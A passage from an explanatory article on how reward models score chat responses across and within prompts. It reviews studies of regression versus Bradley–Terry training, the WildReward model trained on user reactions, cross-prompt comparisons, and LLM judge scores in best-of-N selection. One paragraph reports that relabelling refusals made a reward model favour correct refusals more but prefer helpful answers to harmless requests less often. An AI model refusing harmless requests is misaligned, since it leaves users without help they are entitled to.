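on some rated responses and test it on responses to other prompts. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, this ranks responses exactly as the raw scores do. If b₂ is zero, it ranks them as centred scores do. On HelpSteer, the fitted version changed the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by only −0.011 to +0.018 compared with raw scores, with no clear gain for any model. When the researchers instead chose what fraction of the baseline to subtract, the best fraction on one half of the prompts was zero for every model except Tulu 3, for which it was one tenth on one of the halves.

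For the two Skywork models, a predictor that used only prompt-level information, and so gave all responses to a prompt the same value, selected better responses than centred scores did (3.05 against 2.94 for Skywork-V2, and 3.15 against 2.95 for v0.2). For these models on this dataset, identifying prompts with good answers helped selection more than identifying answers that beat the references.

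## Choosing or training a model for comparisons across prompts

Centring made selection worse on HelpSteer because it removed real differences in quality between prompts. A developer can train or choose a model whose score levels reflect such differences, rather than correct the scores afterwards. A model can learn these levels directly from ratings or from comparisons between responses to different prompts, but not from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

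### Splitting the loss

As shown earlier, the average squared error for one prompt is the variance of the errors (the within-prompt term) plus the squared difference between the mean score and the mean rating (the term for the mean). Suppose people rated two responses 4 and 2, and the model scores them 3 and 2. The errors are −1 and 0, so the average squared error is 0.5. The mean score is 2.5 and the mean rating is 3, so the term for the mean is 0.25. The within-prompt term is the other 0.25. For two responses, it equals a quarter of the squared difference between the score gap and the rating gap, which here is (1 − 2)²/4.

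Each term can reach zero without the other. For example, scores of 3.5 and 1.5 have the right gap but the wrong mean, and scores of 3.5 and 2.5 have the reverse problem.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to train three versions of the same model that differ only in the term for the mean:

| Version | Target for the mean score | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | the prompt's own mean rating, 3 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
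| Permuted means | another prompt's mean rating, say 1 | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.50 |
| Omitted means | none | 0.25 |

The permuted version is a control, because any target for the mean might help training, for instance by keeping the scores in a fixed range. Permuted targets have the same overall distribution as the correct ones but contain no information about the prompt.

### What correct mean ratings add

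The researchers trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters as reward models, using 5,239 HelpSteer training prompts with four rated responses each. They trained every version five times with different random seeds, and matched the starting weights and the order of the data across versions. Each model then scored 4,492 responses to 1,123 held-out prompts, and the researchers kept the top 30 percent:

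| Size | Version | Mean helpfulness of kept responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7B | Permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7B | Omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6B | Correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6B | Permuted means | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6B | Omitted means | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, correct means raised the helpfulness of the selection by 0.118 points over omitted means (interval 0.072 to 0.160) and by 0.111 over permuted means (0.062 to 0.157). At 0.6 billion, the gains were 0.095 over omitted means (0.050 to 0.139) and 0.122 over permuted means (0.067 to 0.180). All four differences were positive for every seed, and the intervals account for variation in both prompts and seeds. Random selection would give a helpfulness of 2.850. The larger omitted-mean model gained 0.376 points over that, and correct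 means increased the gain by almost a third.

The omitted-mean models had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, though by a small margin. A developer who chose among the three versions by a standard benchmark would still have picked one that selects worse responses from a pool.

This experiment comes from a single preprint and uses only small models. The researchers tuned the training settings for regression with correct means and reused them for the controls, which may favour the correct version. Because the training and test ratings come from the same dataset, the result shows that a model can learn which HelpSteer prompts got well-rated answers, but not that other people would rate those answers the same way.

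### Regression and Bradley–Terry training on the same pairs

A second experiment in the preprint adds Bradley–Terry training. All versions learned from 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and then selected from the 378 HelpSteer validation prompts, where random selection gives 2.827. These are the averages for the 1.7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | Mean helpfulness of kept responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
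|---|---|---|
| Regression, correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| Regression, permuted means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
| Regression, omitted means | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |
| Bradley–Terry with rating margins | 3.072 | 0.668 |
| Regression on chosen = 1, rejected = 0 | 3.054 | 0.629 |

With correct means, the regression model selected responses that were rated 0.180 points higher than those the Bradley–Terry model selected (interval 0.124 to 0.244). When the same two models chose the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was only 0.016, with an interval that included zero. So nearly all of the advantage came from comparisons across prompts. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the two models had nearly equal accuracy (0.745 and 0.748).

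The last row shows that a squared-error loss also needs informative ratings. If the chosen response always has a target of 1 and the rejected one a target of 0, every pair has a mean target of 0.5, whether both responses are excellent or both are poor. The version trained on these targets had the lowest between-prompt share of any 1.7-billion-parameter version on HelpSteer2 (0.13), but it selected about as badly as one trained with Bradley–Terry. Rating margins, which encourage a larger score gap when the ratings differ more, didn't help much either, since they also contain only differences between the two responses.

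Correct means helped here even though HelpSteer2 ratings hardly cluster by prompt. Some pairs still happen to contain two good responses and others two bad ones, and the mean rating provides information about this difference that a comparison within each pair leaves out.

The three regression versions also differ in within-prompt accuracy, by up to 3.1 percentage points, so this experiment isolates the mean less cleanly than the first. The researchers lost the weights of two control models and retrained both. The retrained controls again made worse selections than the correct version, by 0.103 points for permuted means and 0.042 for omitted means. Both main methods had the same number of tuning trials, but the researchers judged those trials by within-prompt accuracy. Tuning for pooled selection instead might narrow the gap.

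Wang and colleagues also compared regression with Bradley–Terry training on matched data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite that work for its discussion of filtering by absolute scores. A benchmark that ranks responses within prompts can't determine which method suits such filtering, as the near tie on held-out pairs shows.

### WildReward: learning from users' reactions

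Ratings are expensive, but a user's next message to a chat assistant can reveal what they thought of its reply. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive.

An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the reactions into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement means the user asked a relevant follow-up question, which the researchers count as mild approval. They relabelled some neutral cases as positive if the user reacted well to nearby replies on the same topic, and dropped the rest. This left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

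The model learns three probabilities for each response, namely that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that they are equally far apart. If an offset raised all the scores for one conversation, the probabilities would no longer match the labels, so the loss can correct the offset.

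The results are mixed on benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, and Skywork v0.2 scored 93.1. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial style misleads a model, it scored 69.7 percent, compared with 62.8 for the best of the eight conventional models.

To test comparability across prompts, Peng and colleagues had reward models predict whether a user would receive a response well or badly. They report that WildReward had a significantly higher ROC-AUC than conventional reward models. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Since the two examples can come from different conversations, it tests whether scores share a common scale. But the test favours WildReward, because it was trained on users' reactions, while the conventional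 models were mostly trained on preference pairs.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a more independent check. On HelpSteer, the responses WildReward-8B selected had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six main models, so training for comparability gave no visible advantage on this dataset. Users' satisfaction and annotators' helpfulness ratings are different targets, which may partly explain this.

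Reactions can also contain their own offsets. Suppose people who ask for code report every error, while people who ask for poems rarely complain. The labels for code would then be lower even if the answers were equally good, and the model would learn to treat that difference as a difference in quality. Refusals show how sensitive the levels can be. Users often react badly when an assistant correctly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find and correct about 572 such labels. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the correct refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. They also lowered its accuracy in preferring the helpful answer on harmless requests from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

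### Comparing answers to different questions

Developers who want to keep Bradley–Terry training can ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes. The loss for such a pair is

−log σ(r(x₁, chosen) − r(x₂, rejected))

When two responses answer different prompts, an offset changes the difference between their scores by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so it no longer cancels. In the chess example, comparing such responses corresponds to a match between the two clubs. If enough comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains undetermined.

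The paper's main argument, though, is that such pairs are easier to label correctly. It assumes that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution and that annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger. If s is the standard deviation within a prompt, the expected gap between two responses to that prompt is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. Responses to different prompts can also differ because their prompts have different means. If those means are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the expected gap is

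2√(s² + τ²)/√π

When s and τ are both 1, the expected gap is 1.13 for same-prompt pairs and 1.60 for cross-prompt pairs. The paper models an annotator as choosing the better response with probability σ(β · gap), where a higher β means a more discerning annotator. For β = 1, its figures imply that annotators label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs and 72.5 percent of cross-prompt pairs correctly. The paper also proves a version of the result for other symmetric distributions with a single peak.

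The experiments used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each) and mainly two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each reward model learned from 40,000 comparisons, either between two responses to one prompt or between two randomly drawn prompt–response pairs. It then chose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Training on comparisons across prompts generally led to better choices.

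In further tests, cross-prompt pairs helped most when the two responses in the same-prompt pair had similar scores. For each prompt, the researchers scored ten responses and built the same-prompt pair from either the middle two or the best and worst. With the middle two, ordinary training often produced reward models that couldn't improve on the language model's usual answers, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. With the best and worst, cross-prompt pairs had little advantage but did no evident harm. Randomly drawn responses to one prompt had score gaps about as small as those between the middle two.

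The researchers labelled these pairs using scores from existing "golden" reward models, not human judgments, and added errors according to the formula with β. If a golden model adds its own offset to a prompt's scores, that offset counts as true quality in every cross-prompt label. The evaluation tested only choices among responses to the same prompt, so it couldn't detect such an error or show whether the trained models compare better across prompts. The experiments do support the narrower claim that a reward model learns more from pairs with larger gaps when the labels follow the assumed error pattern.

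### Whether people would agree

The formula for annotators' mistakes uses the same β for both kinds of pair. In practice people may find it harder to say whether a tax answer is better than a poem than to choose between two tax answers. In the example, cross-prompt labels lose their advantage in accuracy if β falls below 1/√2, or 71 percent of its value for same-prompt pairs. More generally, under the same assumptions, the break-even fraction is

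√(1 − between-prompt share of true quality)

With the share of 0.26 observed in HelpSteer ratings, β can fall by only about 14 percent before cross-prompt labels become less accurate than same-prompt labels. With HelpSteer2's share of about zero, any fall makes them less accurate. Correcting for noisy ratings would raise the HelpSteer share and allow a larger fall, of up to a third for the highest corrected value (0.55). Cross-prompt labels may be worth collecting even if they are less accurate, because same-prompt pairs contain no direct information about levels.

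Some evidence suggests that people partly agree about which prompts got better answers. The correlation of 0.38 between the two halves of the HelpSteer ratings, mentioned earlier, is well above zero, although one annotator may have rated several responses to the same prompt, which could inflate the correlation. But these are ratings of single responses, so they don't show how often two people would agree when asked to compare a tax answer directly with a poem.

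If people split evenly between the two answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the scores are equal, so the model learns to score them equally, which is reasonable. A shared bias is more harmful. If most annotators choose the poem because it is more fun to read, the model will learn an offset in favour of poems.

Ratings have a similar problem, so the instructions need to state what people should compare. "Which answer better served the person who asked?" is more precise than "Which is better?" A developer can test the question cheaply by having three people judge the same 200 cross-prompt pairs and 200 same-prompt pairs. If they agree much less on the cross-prompt pairs, the developer can clarify the criterion or restrict comparisons to similar tasks.

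### Testing a scorer on the decision it will make

High within-prompt accuracy doesn't guarantee that a scorer will choose well from responses pooled across prompts. It is also a mistake to rely on a scorer's overall agreement with quality labels when choosing among responses to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines this second mistake on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat assistants. GPT-5 graded four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 within prompts.

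Most of the variance lay between prompts, 74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the reference scores. The overall correlation can be split accordingly:

0.47 = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

When r_within is 0.27, the last term is about 0.06. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

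Landesberg measures the usefulness of the choices by their recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

For four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74. Choosing the best gives a recovery of 100 percent, but choosing the second best gives −27 percent, because 0.70 is below the average. In the experiment, recovery was 21.0 percent (18.9 to 23.3), and the judge found the best response 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random choice.

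Ties were part of the problem, since the judge used only about 20 grades and gave both responses the same grade in 67 percent of pairs. When the same judge compared the two responses directly on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. That set included 500 easy control pairs, and the gain was less reliable in choosing among four responses.

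The test was also hard because two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions, which often made differences within a prompt small. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given. But the arithmetic applies to any scorer whose overall agreement comes mostly from differences between prompts.

A scorer therefore needs a test that matches its use:

| Decision | Measure on held-out prompts | Compare with |
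|---|---|---|
| Best response to one prompt | recovery, or how often the scorer finds the best response | a random choice |
| Pooled selection | mean rating of the responses kept, at the planned fraction | random selection and the current scorer |
| One threshold | share accepted, and share of accepted responses that are bad | the same figures on the data used to set it |
| Ranking assistants on different prompts | agreement with a human ranking | the scorer's ranking on identical prompts |

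For pooled selection, the ratings have to use one standard for all prompts. The test set also has to include prompts whose responses all got the same rating. These prompts don't affect within-prompt accuracy, because none of their responses is better than another, but a good pooled selection would keep all four responses to a prompt if each deserves a 4.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared two rules for choosing among nine scorers, using one half of the HelpSteer prompts to choose and the other half to test. Choosing by the quality of the selected responses gave a mean rating 0.040 points higher than choosing by within-prompt accuracy (0.007 to 0.079). The whole gain came from one of the two halves, where the quality rule picked ArmoRM and the accuracy rule picked DPA. The gain disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. The scorer with the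 highest RewardBench accuracy selected responses rated 0.04 to 0.09 points lower than those the best scorer selected.

Measuring differences this small requires a large test set. With 378 prompts and four rated responses to each, the preprint's estimates of how centring changed selected helpfulness had an uncertainty of about ±0.06 to ±0.10 points. Using a quarter as many prompts would roughly double that uncertainty. The smaller set could still detect a loss of 0.3 points, but it would be too small for choosing between two good scorers.
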